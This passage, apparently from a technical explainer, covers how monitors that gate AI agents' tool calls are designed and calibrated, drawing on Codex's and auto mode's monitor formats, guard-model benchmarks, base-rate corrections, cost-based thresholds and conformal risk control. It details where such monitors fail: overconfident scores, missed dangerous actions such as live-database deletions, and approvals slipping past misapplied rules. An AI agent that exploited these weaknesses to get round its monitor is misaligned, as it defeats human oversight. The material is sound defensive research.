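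Denying by default is safer for tools the operator hasn't thought about, but in the Strands design a policy permits a tool by name. Permission for a general command-line tool is therefore as broad as the script permissions that auto mode suspends. A rule meant to stop a deletion request has to examine the request itself, or the host has to refuse it.

### Reasoning before or after the verdict

A model writes from left to right, so each field can depend only on what comes before it, and an explanation that follows the verdict can't change it. Yet the first form for Codex's monitor put the risk level and the score before the rationale and evidence. The order probably did little harm, because the monitor ran on GPT-5.4 with a low reasoning setting and could reason before starting the form, which a model that writes only the form can't do.

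Field order also explains part of a dispute about whether fixed formats make models perform worse. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave models the same tasks in free text and under increasingly strict formats. Performance on reasoning tasks fell, generally by more as the format became stricter, although a strict format helped on some classification tasks. When GPT-3.5 Turbo had to join the last letters of several words and reply in JSON, it always put its answer before its reason, so it had to answer without first working through the problem.

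Kurt (2024) replied in *Say What You Mean* for .txt, a company that makes software for structured output. Kurt argued that the paper had used different prompts for the free and structured answers. Kurt reran three of its reasoning tasks on a small Llama model with better-matched prompts, and structured output did at least as well as free answers on all three. The company had a commercial interest in this result, but *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) also found small gains from constrained decoding, including on school mathematics problems.

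*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) helps to reconcile these findings. It shows mathematically that a format with room only for the final answer can limit which problems a model can solve. When the researchers let models reason freely and constrained only the parts that had to follow a grammar, accuracy on symbolic reasoning tests rose by up to 10 percentage points. The harm therefore seems to come mainly from leaving the model no room to reason, and less from the format itself. These experiments used mathematics and logic problems and mostly tested small, older models, so they are only indirect evidence about a monitor that judges commands.

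Having the monitor reason before it answers can make its score less reliable. Bachar and colleagues tested moderation prompts with and without written reasoning, all with structured answers. Reasoning inflated the models' confidence and harmed calibration, so the team left it out of its reported results. This is probably because once a model has written "this therefore breaks the rule", it will give the matching label a probability close to 1, even if the preceding argument was finely balanced.

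The best order thus depends on whether the gate uses a verdict or a score. If the verdict takes several steps to reach, such as working out what a script would delete, the monitor should reason first. For a score, it may be better to ask for the label directly. An operator can do both in separate calls, much as auto mode runs its one-token filter before the reasoning stage. If the two answers disagree about an irreversible action, the gate can hold the action.

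### Two labels, three labels or a score

A monitor that can return only "VIOLATION" or "SAFE" must return one of them even when the evidence is weak, and the gate can't distinguish that guess from a confident answer. A third label solves this only if everyone agrees on what it means. In Dreadnode's guard for agents, the monitor can return "allow", "deny" or "ask", and "ask" passes the decision to the user.

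Qwen3Guard, a family of safety models that Alibaba's Qwen team released in 2025, labels texts "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". "Controversial" covers material that some policies would permit and others would not, so a strict operator can count it as unsafe and a lenient one as safe. The label describes the text rather than the model's confidence, so a monitor can assign it with high confidence. A gate that treated every "controversial" answer as "undecided" would send human reviewers many cases that a clearer policy could settle.

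For the database call, "undecided" is the more useful third label, because PocketOS has one policy on deleting live data but it is unclear whether this volume contains any. "Controversial" suits a company that supplies one monitor to customers with different standards, such as a children's game and a forum for adults.

A score from 0 to 100 lets the operator rank cases and move the threshold without rewriting the policy. It appears to carry more information than either kind of label, but a gate with one threshold checks only whether the score is above or below it. A single number can also hide why a case is doubtful. A score of 70 might mean modest damage without permission, which may need only a snapshot, or severe damage with permission, which may call for a confirmation.

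### Why Codex's monitor needed more than a score

In OpenAI's Codex, *Add guardian approval MVP* asked the monitor for a risk level (low, medium or high) and a risk score from 0 to 100. The gate ignored the level and approved any action with a score below 80, so it would have approved an action that the monitor rated "high" with a score of 70.

The form had no field for the user's permission, so the monitor had to include it in the score. A later revision of the prompt instructed the monitor to score clearly destructive actions at least 80, but to mark an action as low or medium risk if the user had approved it after learning of the danger. Deleting a live database could then be recorded as low risk because the user had approved it. The prompt also included the threshold, so the score was little more than a yes or no.

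Codex's later format separates the two judgements. As Vaughan describes it, the monitor rates the risk as low, medium, high or critical, and the user's authorisation as unknown, low, medium or high. It also returns an outcome and a written rationale. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* sets out how the ratings combine:

| Risk level | Rule in the later policy |
|---|---|
| Low or medium | May proceed if the policy allows it |
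| High | Needs enough user authorisation and no matching deny rule |
| Critical | Denied |

A user can now authorise a high-risk action without the monitor having to classify it as safe, but critical actions are blocked even if the user authorises them. If a harmful action gets through, the new format also lets the operator see whether the monitor underestimated the damage or overestimated what the user had permitted. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at both judgements, but they don't report separate error rates, so outsiders can't tell which judgement causes more misses.

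The first version was more robust in one respect, because its code turned the score into a decision. In the later version, the combination rule is part of the policy the monitor reads, and the monitor returns the outcome itself. A monitor that misapplies the rule could rate an action critical and still approve it. An operator who adopts this format can guard against that by having code apply the same three rows to the ratings and refuse the action whenever the result is stricter than the monitor's outcome.

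### One question per rule or one overall judgement

Auto mode's monitor weighs more than twenty block rules, their exceptions and the user's consent in one judgement. Asking about each rule separately would show which rule produces the errors and keep a long policy from distracting the monitor, but each extra question adds another chance of a false alarm. If each of 20 questions had a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, and the errors were independent, the gate would wrongly stop 7.7% of harmless calls. Real errors overlap, so the actual rate would be lower, though still above 0.4% unless they overlapped completely.

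Separate questions also work poorly for rules with exceptions. A rule against deleting stored data has to be read together with its exception for volumes that the agent created itself. If the monitor is given only the rule, it will flag a harmless deletion, and code will then have to determine that the exception applies.

Code can reduce the number of questions by selecting the rules relevant to the call. A deletion might need only three of the twenty, which would lower the combined false-alarm rate in the example to about 1.2%. For most calls, one overall judgement that names the governing rule is probably enough. Separate questions are worth asking for the few rules whose violations are irreversible, with each question including the rule's exceptions.

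## Can the monitor's score be read as a probability?

In the PocketOS example, the monitor returned "block" with a score of 0.9, and the gate compared that number with a threshold of 0.5. This comparison only requires dangerous calls to score higher than harmless ones. An operator who wants to weigh the harm of a wrong block against the harm of a wrong release also needs the scores to match real frequencies, so that about 90% of the calls that score 0.9 are violations. Language models' raw scores rarely meet that standard, and scores that meet it on a test set can still be badly wrong in use.

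### Three ways to get a score

The score can be the probability that the model gives to the token stating its verdict. For each permitted label the model computes a number called a logit, written z here, and the software converts the logits into a probability:

p(block) = exp(z_block) / (exp(z_block) + exp(z_allow))

Alternatively, the prompt can ask the model to state its confidence, for example from 1 to 10. This works with any model, but the stated numbers tend to cluster. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that one conventional model gave a confidence of about 85% or 95% for more than 80% of its answers to trivia questions.

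The operator can also run the monitor several times, with some randomness in its output, and use the share of "block" verdicts as the score. If four out of five runs return "block", the score is 0.8. Five runs take about five times as much compute as one and can produce only six different scores. Repeated runs also do little to reveal mistakes that the monitor makes consistently. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) had a reasoning guard model, which screens prompts and replies for harmful content, generate its reasoning several times for each case. Two runs on the same text disagreed only 2.5% of the time, but the guard was wrong far more often.

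*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared the three kinds of score on the same moderation cases. Token probability was the best at separating correct verdicts from wrong ones for all six general-purpose models, and agreement among five samples was the worst for five of them. But stated confidence was closer than raw token probability to the observed share of correct verdicts. An operator who can get both should usually prefer token probability, because a simple rescaling can correct scores that are too high or too low but can't make them better at separating correct verdicts from wrong ones.

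Many operators don't have that choice. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, note that closed reasoning models generally don't reveal their logits, and Hu ran into this with OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini. An operator using such a model can still ask it to state its confidence or sample it repeatedly, or could take the score from a second model whose weights are open. With open weights, the operator could also use the method in *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), which trains a small linear classifier on a judge model's internal activations to estimate how likely its verdict is to be right.

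### Measuring calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error. It sorts cases into bands by the monitor's confidence in its verdict, then compares the average confidence in each band with the share of verdicts that were correct. Confidence here refers to whichever verdict the monitor gave, so a violation score of 0.1 counts as 0.9 confidence in "allow". Here is an invented example with 1,000 cases:

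| Confidence band | Cases | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 700 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.105 |

The last column adds up to 0.13, so the calibration error is 13%. In symbols, with n_b cases in band b and N cases in all:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share correct_b − average confidence_b|

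A monitor can have a low calibration error and still be useless. If half the cases are harmful, a monitor that always answers "allow" with a confidence of 0.5 has a calibration error of zero but catches none of the harmful cases.

### Temperature scaling

The monitor in the table is overconfident, like most language models. Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing the logits by a single number T, the temperature. With two labels, it is easiest to start from the log-odds of the score p:

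z = ln(p / (1 − p))

scaled score = 1 / (1 + exp(−z / T))

A temperature above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes scores towards 0 or 1. The operator picks the temperature T that makes the correct labels of a calibration set most probable. A raw score of 0.99 has log-odds z of about 4.6. A temperature of 2.7 lowers that score to 0.85, and a temperature of 9 lowers it to 0.62.

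Temperature scaling keeps all cases in the same order and moves no score across 0.5, so it changes none of the decisions of a gate that acts at 0.5. It can change decisions at any other fixed threshold. With a temperature of 5.7, a raw score must exceed 0.999996 for the scaled score to reach 0.9, so a gate that kept its old threshold of 0.9 would block far less.

### What Safety-Flag found

Hu built Safety-Flag from seven public safety benchmarks, taking about 200 items from each and roughly 1,400 in all, with harmful and harmless items in about equal numbers. The items include prompts, conversations, statements about social groups and descriptions of immoral acts. Every model had to either flag an item or leave it alone. Six were general-purpose models with open weights:

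| Model | False alarms | Misses | Calibration error | Error on harmful items | Error on harmless items | Fitted temperature | Calibration error after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 12.6% | 8.0% | 17.2% | 5.9 | 3.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 16.8% | 7.3% | 26.4% | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 19.5% | 25.0% | 13.9% | 8.1 | 5.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 19.7% | 8.5% | 32.2% | 5.7 | 3.5% |
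| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 12.7% | 31.0% | 6.3% | 2.7 | 4.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 36.8% | 3.0% | 73.0% | 9.0 | 11.8% |

Llama flagged 85% of the harmless items. OLMo missed 54% of the harmful ones, although it would look like one of the two best models here by calibration error alone.

To test scaling, Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the items and measured calibration error on the other half, over 20 random splits. The error fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. All the temperatures were well above 1, so every model had been overconfident. Scaling changed no verdicts, so Llama still flagged 85% of the harmless items, but with less confidence.

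Scaling also did not change the ranking of items by confidence, which determines how much human review can help. If people reviewed the half of the items on which a model was least confident, the error rate on the other half would be 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 13.6% over all items. For OLMo, it would fall only from 32.2% to 24.7%, because OLMo made many of its errors with high confidence.

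Even a perfectly calibrated monitor would show gaps in the errors by class. Of 100 items that such a monitor scores at 0.8, 80 are harmful. At a threshold of 0.5 it flags all 100, so it is right about all 80 harmful items and wrong about all 20 harmless ones. The two columns are more useful for predicting what happens when the mix of cases changes. If nearly all cases were harmless and resembled the benchmark's harmless items, Llama's overall calibration error would approach 73%, and OLMo's 6%.

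The best choice of model also depends on the share of cases that are harmful. Hu finds that OLMo has the lowest total loss when at most 5% of cases are harmful and a miss is no worse than a false alarm. For a monitor that guards a live database, a miss is far worse than a false alarm.

Small changes to the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. In the standard prompt, the letter A meant "flag" and B meant "do not flag". Hu swapped the letters for four models on three of the benchmarks. In four of the twelve combinations, a model that had mainly missed harm began mainly raising false alarms, or the reverse. On the moral-judgement items, OLMo went from 3% false alarms and 80% misses to 73% false alarms and 2% misses. An operator should therefore fit the temperature with the exact prompt the monitor will use, and refit it whenever the prompt or the model changes.

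### Are dedicated guard models better calibrated?

Hu also tested four guard models trained specifically for moderation, but left out the moral-judgement items because such models are not meant to judge them.

| Model | False alarms | Misses | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the six general-purpose models | 32.9% | 18.2% | 20.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 9.2% |
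| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 17.8% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 7.6% |

All four guards raised fewer false alarms and had lower calibration errors than the general-purpose models did on average. WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because their training data overlapped with the benchmarks of the same names, but without those benchmarks the guards' average calibration error was still only 13%. ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful items, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. A guard's score may be meaningful for the policy it learned but give an operator very little information about violations of a different one.

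Earlier work found guard models overconfident. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine of them on twelve datasets. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for replies, and several models gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence.

Temperature scaling helped much less in that study. Liu and colleagues fitted each temperature on one small dataset and applied it to all the others. For the original Llama Guard, the average error on prompts fell only from 28.5% to 26.3%. For a guard called MD-Judge, the error on replies rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. They also tried measuring a model's bias on an empty input and dividing it out, which needs no labelled cases. This helped most of the guards on prompts but raised MD-Judge's error to 33.3%.

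The most likely reason for Hu's better results is that the fitting and test items came from the same pool, although the two studies also tested different models. *UniGuard* (2026) shows a similar problem with thresholds. It set a confidence threshold at which its guard should decide 80% of cases itself. On three unfamiliar benchmarks, the guard decided only 34% to 42% of cases without special calibration training, compared with 73% to 78% with it. An operator can't assume that a published temperature or threshold will work on other cases.

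### Errors made with high confidence

Calibration error is an average, so it can hide the errors that matter most when a score threshold decides whether to impose a sanction. If a monitor gives a harmless account a violation score of 0.99, the account will be sanctioned under almost any threshold. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured how often guard models were wrong with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard was the best of 13 guards at ranking harmful texts above harmless ones, yet it made considerably more of these confident errors than the team's own model, LLaDA-Guard.

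The team traced some of this overconfidence to single suspicious phrases. They showed the guards each prompt a little at a time and recorded the score at each step. The conventional guards' scores often jumped from low to near certainty when a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, even if the rest of the prompt made it harmless. LLaDA-Guard instead estimates how probable the whole text would be if it were unsafe and if it were safe, then compares the two. Its scores rose more gradually, and its calibration error of 8.75% was the lowest of the 13. LLaDA-Guard's developers ran these tests themselves, but they included it in the same comparison as the other guards.

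Log loss penalises confident errors heavily. It is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the monitor gave to the correct answer. An answer of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and giving the truth a probability of only 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. In the tests by Lek and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma 9B had similar calibration errors (12.7% and 11.9%) but very different log losses (1.69 and 0.40). By this measure, Llama Guard 4's probabilities were worse than answering 0.5 every time. The same is true of all six general-purpose models in Hu's study before scaling, which had log losses between 0.73 and 2.44. Their scores still helped to rank cases, but they should not have been read as probabilities.

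### Does reasoning first make the score better or worse?

The evidence conflicts. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model to detect unsafe text and tested it with and without written reasoning. Reasoning raised overall accuracy, but when they set the threshold to flag at most 1% of harmless texts, the model caught 40.0% of the unsafe texts without reasoning and only 13.8% with it.

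To find out why, they interrupted the reasoning after each token and recorded the probability of "unsafe". For one harmless prompt, it rose from 0.09 to 0.99. The average over all false alarms also rose, but partly because a false alarm by definition ends with a high score. Stronger evidence that reasoning raises the scores is that the model's wrong verdicts without reasoning mostly had moderate scores. A stricter threshold can filter out a false alarm at 0.6 but not one at 0.99.

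In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) found that at a 1% false-alarm rate, a small guard that only outputs labels caught 44.8% of harmful cases, while a reasoning guard caught 10.1%. The guards also differed in architecture, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. In a study of image and text guards, Na also found that 99.8% of a reasoning guard's scores were practically 0 or 1, which leaves an operator almost no room to adjust the threshold. A guard without reasoning had a calibration error of 4.3%, and fitting a single temperature parameter reduced it to 1.5%.

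Yoon and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They compared six reasoning models with conventional versions of the same models on six sets of questions, and the reasoning models' stated confidence was better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. Their confidence became more accurate as they reasoned, especially when they considered alternatives and backtracked. Hu reports a similar case in moderation, where a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason had a calibration error of 10.9%, against 36.8% for the original. But the original flagged almost everything, which left a lot of room for improvement, and the extra training changed more than whether the model reasoned.

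Part of the disagreement comes from the kind of score. Chegini and colleagues tested both kinds on the reasoning model QwQ-32B, again allowing 1% false alarms:

| Score | Harmful cases caught without reasoning | Harmful cases caught with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Reasoning made the stated confidence more useful and the token probability less useful, which fits both their main result and that of Yoon and colleagues. *CALIBER* (2026) adds that confidence before reasoning estimates how likely the model is to get such a case right, while confidence after reasoning estimates whether the specific answer it reached is right.

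The amount of reasoning matters too. Mei and colleagues found that four reasoning models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers, and that longer reasoning made this worse. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reports the same pattern on questions about climate and health. Letting the model search for evidence helped far more than letting it think longer. Some reasoning may therefore be better than none, but a lot of it makes the model overconfident.

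For a gate that must keep false alarms rare, the best-supported choice is the token probability before any reasoning. If the provider hides token probabilities, the monitor should reason for a moderate time and then state its confidence. Averaging the token-based scores from before and after reasoning is also promising. When Chegini and colleagues tried this on tests that check answers against source documents, the average performed about as well as the better of the two scores or outperformed it. Most of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so an operator should repeat the comparison on the current monitor before relying on these results.

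### Correcting for the base rate

Even a perfectly calibrated score holds only for the mix of cases on which the operator calibrated it. Safety-Flag and many other test sets are about half harmful, whereas in the hypothetical month at PocketOS only 20 of 10,000 calls were. The correction is easiest in odds, which are the probability of a violation divided by the probability of no violation:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

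When half the cases in a set are harmful, the base-rate odds are 1. A calibrated score of 0.9 then means odds of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so a harmful case is nine times as likely as a harmless one to get this score. If only 0.2% of cases are harmful, the odds at the same score are 9 × 0.002 / 0.998, or about 0.018, which is a probability of about 1.8%.

Counting cases gives the same result. Suppose 9% of harmful calls and 1% of harmless calls get a score of about 0.9. In a test set with 1,000 of each, 90 harmful calls and 10 harmless ones get that score, so 90% of the calls with that score are harmful. In the month of 10,000 calls, about 2 harmful calls and 100 harmless ones get it, so about 2% are harmful.

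| Calibrated score on a half-harmful set | Probability of a violation at a base rate of 0.2% |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 16.6% |
| 0.999 | 66.7% |
| 0.9998 | 90.9% |

Correcting for a base rate of 0.2% lowers every score's log-odds by 6.2. Temperature scaling on a balanced set can't do this, because it always leaves a score of 0.5 at 0.5, so an operator needs both adjustments. With Mistral's temperature of 5.7, a raw score of 0.99 becomes 0.69 on a half-harmful set, and the base-rate correction then lowers it to less than half a percent.

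The correction assumes that only the mix of harmful and harmless cases changes, and that each kind scores the same way in use as in the test set. This is often false. Some benchmarks deliberately include harmless prompts that look dangerous, and ordinary work may contain few of them. If harmless calls in use reached 0.9 only a tenth as often as in the test set, the probability would be about 15% instead of 1.8%. If harmful calls were harder to recognise in use, it would be lower than 1.8%. The base rate is also an estimate, and doubling it to 0.4% would raise the probability from 1.8% to 3.5%.

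A stated confidence is harder to correct, because nobody knows what base rate an answer of "90%" reflects. The operator has to collect cases that received that answer, have people label them, and count the violations.

Scores tuned on balanced benchmarks are therefore most misleading when the gate uses them to punish people. Suppose a platform suspends accounts at a score of 0.9, after confirming that 90% of cases with that score were violations in a test set where half the cases were harmful. If 0.2% of the platform's accounts break the rule, about 982 of every 1,000 accounts with that score are innocent, and only the remaining 1.8% are violators. A 1.8% chance that a database command will destroy live data, however, may be reason enough to hold the command. Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

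To be 90% sure at this base rate, the platform would need a balanced-set score of about 0.9998. If the monitor's scores are accurate at that level, only about one harmless case should get that score for every 4,500 harmful ones. Safety-Flag has about 700 harmful items, so a benchmark of its size is too small to check this. A confidence scale from 1 to 10 can't express such a score. The platform would do better to have people judge a random sample of the real accounts that its monitor scores highest, without seeing the scores, and use the share of actual violations as its probability.

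## Where should the threshold be set?

An operator who has a trustworthy probability of a violation can calculate the threshold from the harm that each kind of error does. Call the probability p, the cost of a false alarm C_FA and the cost of a miss C_M. If the gate acts, the case was harmless with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA. If the gate does nothing, the expected cost is p × C_M. Acting is cheaper when

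p × C_M > (1 − p) × C_FA

and solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses this formula to decide which security alerts to escalate. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the harm from a miss to the harm from a false alarm. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) applies the rule to documents that an attacker may have planted for a model to retrieve. It treats the ratio as a governance input, which the people responsible for the system have to choose because test data can't show how much worse one error is than the other.

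### Thresholds for a command and for an account

When auto mode wrongly blocks a command, the only harm, according to Anthropic, is a single retry. If an operator judges the damage from a typical dangerous command to be 200 times as bad as that retry, the gate should hold any call with more than a 0.5% probability of being a violation. By contrast, if wrongly erasing a business's account is 50 times as bad as leaving a fraudster's account open a little longer, the platform should erase an account only when the probability of fraud is above 98%.

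The table applies the rule to five consequences, using invented costs. The last column converts each threshold into the score needed from a monitor calibrated on a test set where half the cases are harmful, assuming that 0.2% of real cases are harmful.

| Consequence | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Threshold | Score on a half-harmful set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the deletion of a live database | 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.05 |
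| Hold an ordinary shell command | 1 | 200 | 0.5% | 0.71 |
| Hide a post until someone reviews it | 1 | 4 | 20% | 0.992 |
| Suspend an account for a day | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.998 |
| Erase an account | 50 | 1 | 98% | 0.99996 |

One monitor could supply the score for every row, but no single threshold would suit them all. A threshold of 0.71 would delete thousands of innocent accounts on a large platform, and one of 0.99996 would let almost any command run. Some software already lets each operator set the threshold. In the system that *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes, a guard model computes the probability of the label "unsafe", and the software acts when that probability reaches the operator's threshold.

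In the first row, the average call is already at 0.2%, which is 20 times the 0.01% threshold. The gate should therefore hold every deletion of a live database unless the monitor finds strong evidence that it is safe. In practice, this is close to a fixed rule that a person must confirm such deletions, and the fixed rule is easier to check.

Operators will disagree about how bad each kind of error is, but anyone can use the formula in reverse to calculate what an existing threshold implies. The first version of Codex's monitor had a cutoff of 80 out of 100. If the score were a probability, that cutoff would imply that wrongly blocking an action was four times as bad as wrongly approving one, which OpenAI presumably didn't believe. The score was a rating of risk, which is a good reason not to use it in this formula.

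The formula also assumes that all errors of the same kind are equally harmful. Wrongly allowing an agent to delete a company's bookings does more harm than wrongly allowing it to delete a scratch volume, so the gate might choose the threshold based on the severity that the monitor enters in its form. However, if the monitor underestimates the severity, the gate will also apply a more lenient threshold.

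### Why most blocks can be wrong

In the same hypothetical month of 10,000 calls, 20 of them harmful, a gate with the error rates Anthropic published for auto mode (0.4% false alarms and 17% misses) would block about 17 of the harmful calls and about 40 of the 9,980 harmless ones. Only about 29% of its blocks would be correct.

*Agentic Security* (2026), a study of AI tools for penetration testing, writes this calculation in odds:

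odds that a block is right = base-rate odds × (share of harmful cases caught / false-alarm rate)

Here the ratio in brackets is 0.83 / 0.004, or about 208. Base-rate odds of 0.002 multiplied by 208 give about 0.42, which is a probability of 29%. The same monitor looks very different at other base rates:

| Share of cases that are harmful | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|
| 0.02% | 4% |
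| 0.2% | 29% |
| 2% | 81% |
| 10% | 96% |

Using the harm values for an ordinary shell command, the 40 false alarms cause 40 units of harm and the 17 correct blocks prevent 3,400, so the gate is well worth having. If the same verdicts were used to erase accounts, 40 of the 57 erased accounts would belong to innocent people. For 98% of erasures to be correct while the monitor still catches 83% of violators, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless account in 30,000.

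Even that would not fully satisfy the cost rule, which applies to each case separately. The share of correct blocks is an average over every case above the threshold, including the obvious ones. Suppose a platform erases 100 accounts, 90 of them with a violation probability of 99.9% and 10 with a probability of 60%. About 96% of the erasures are right, so a platform that checks only its overall accuracy would not notice that four of the last ten accounts are probably innocent.

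### False alarms add up

A false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call sounds negligible, but a busy agent makes many calls. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n harmless calls is

1 − (1 − 0.004)^n

which is 98% for 1,000 calls. The expected number of false alarms is four whether or not the errors are independent, but dependence concentrates them in fewer sessions.

Gao (2026) argues in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that operators should measure false alarms over the unit that a false alarm disrupts, such as a task or a request. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of individual steps and its errors are independent, a harmless ten-step task has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. If nothing is known about how errors on different steps are related, the rate for the task could be anywhere between 5% and 50%, so operators can't work it out from the rate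 for single steps alone.

For a coding agent, four false alarms in 1,000 calls mean four retries. But if a platform judges each message separately and closes an account after the first flag, a harmless user who writes 1,000 messages would almost certainly lose the account at that rate. To keep the risk for that user at 1%, the false-alarm rate per message would have to be about 0.001%, roughly 400 times lower than auto mode's rate per call. The platform should therefore calibrate its threshold on whole accounts, treating each account's full history as one case.

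### How little a small test proves

The 17% miss rate comes from 9 misses in 52 dangerous actions, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 8% to 30%. In the hypothetical month, the low end would mean missing one or two harmful calls, and the high end would mean missing six. The false-alarm rate is much more certain because it comes from 10,000 calls. The monitor raised 40 false alarms on those calls, which gives an interval of roughly 0.3% to 0.5%.

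A test without any misses proves less than it seems to. If the true miss rate were α, the chance of seeing no miss in m independent harmful cases would be (1 − α)^m. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below α, the operator needs enough cases to push this chance down to 5%:

m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

| Miss rate to rule out | Harmful cases needed, with no miss |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
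| 0.1% | 2,995 |

To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of harmful calls, an operator needs 299 harmful test cases if the monitor misses none of them, and 473 if it misses one. If 0.2% of real calls are harmful, the operator would have to label about 150,000 to find 299 harmful ones. Synthetic cases avoid this work, but results on them apply to real cases only if the two are equally hard for the monitor to recognise.

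The formula also applies to false alarms. Harmless cases are plentiful, but sanctions require an extremely low false alarm rate. A platform needs about 90,000 harmless accounts without a single false alarm to show that it wrongly flags fewer than one in 30,000. Someone also has to confirm that all of those accounts are harmless.

Sometimes no threshold qualifies. One of Gao's tests, on web tasks, had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration, and certifying even a 10% false-alarm rate takes 29. Gao's procedure therefore set no threshold, rather than reporting that it had observed no false alarms. Operators need a plan for this outcome, and for irreversible actions the obvious one is to require a person's approval until there are enough cases.

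### Conformal risk control

Most operators try many thresholds on the same labelled cases and keep the best, which favours thresholds that did well on those cases by chance. Conformal risk control corrects for this. The operator picks a limit α on the average loss, and the method selects the most permissive threshold that keeps the average loss within that limit.

Suppose the gate lets an action run if its risk score is at most τ. For each labelled case i, the loss L_i(τ) is 1 if the action is harmful and the gate lets it run, and 0 otherwise. With n labelled cases, the method chooses the largest τ for which

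(L_1(τ) + … + L_n(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 in the numerator stands for the next, unlabelled case. The method counts it as the worst possible outcome, a harmful action that the gate let through. If the order of the cases carries no information (a condition called exchangeability), the next case is statistically no different from the n labelled ones, and its expected loss is at most α.

The limit can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), so a limit of 1% needs at least 99 labelled cases. The bound also requires that a more permissive threshold never reduces the loss on any case. The loss above meets this condition because a higher τ only lets more actions run. The share of executed actions that are harmful can violate it, since a higher τ might release many harmless actions and so lower that share. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), the paper that introduced the method, proves that without this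 condition the true risk can exceed the limit by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes one repair, which replaces each loss with the worst loss at that threshold or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee but can make the gate much stricter than necessary.

### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (2021) handles losses of either kind and gives a stronger guarantee. It treats the choice as a series of statistical tests. For each candidate threshold, the operator assumes that the true error rate is above α and calculates how likely the observed result, or a better one, would then be. For k misses in m harmful cases, this probability is at most

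P = Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(m, j) × α^j × (1 − α)^(m − j)

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of m. A small P is evidence that the threshold is safe enough.

A simple version tests thresholds in order from strictest to most permissive, stops at the first failure, and keeps the last threshold that passed. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) also uses this version. The fixed order removes the need to correct for running many tests, because the procedure can choose a threshold that is too permissive only if it passes the first such threshold in the sequence. The chance of that is at most the level of the test, usually called δ.

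Suppose there are 500 harmful cases, the limit on the miss rate is 5%, and δ is 5%. The gate blocks any call whose probability of a violation is above the threshold.

| Threshold | Misses | Observed miss rate | P if the true rate were 5% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 1.6% | 0.006% | Passes |
| 0.2% | 14 | 2.8% | 1.1% | Passes |
| 0.5% | 22 | 4.4% | 31% | Fails |

Learn then Test selects 0.2%. An operator who only required an observed miss rate below 5% would select 0.5%. Conformal risk control would also accept 0.5%, since (22 + 1) / 501 is 4.6%. With these 500 cases, conformal risk control allows up to 24 misses, compared with 16 for Learn then Test.

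Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested models that choose between options and attach a probability to each. The gate was meant to guarantee a set accuracy among the cases it decided alone. Each of the 190 evaluations repeated the choice of threshold on thousands of random calibration sets. Thresholds based on the observed rate violated the guarantee in 147 evaluations, while those from Learn then Test violated it in none.

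### Results with monitors and phone agents

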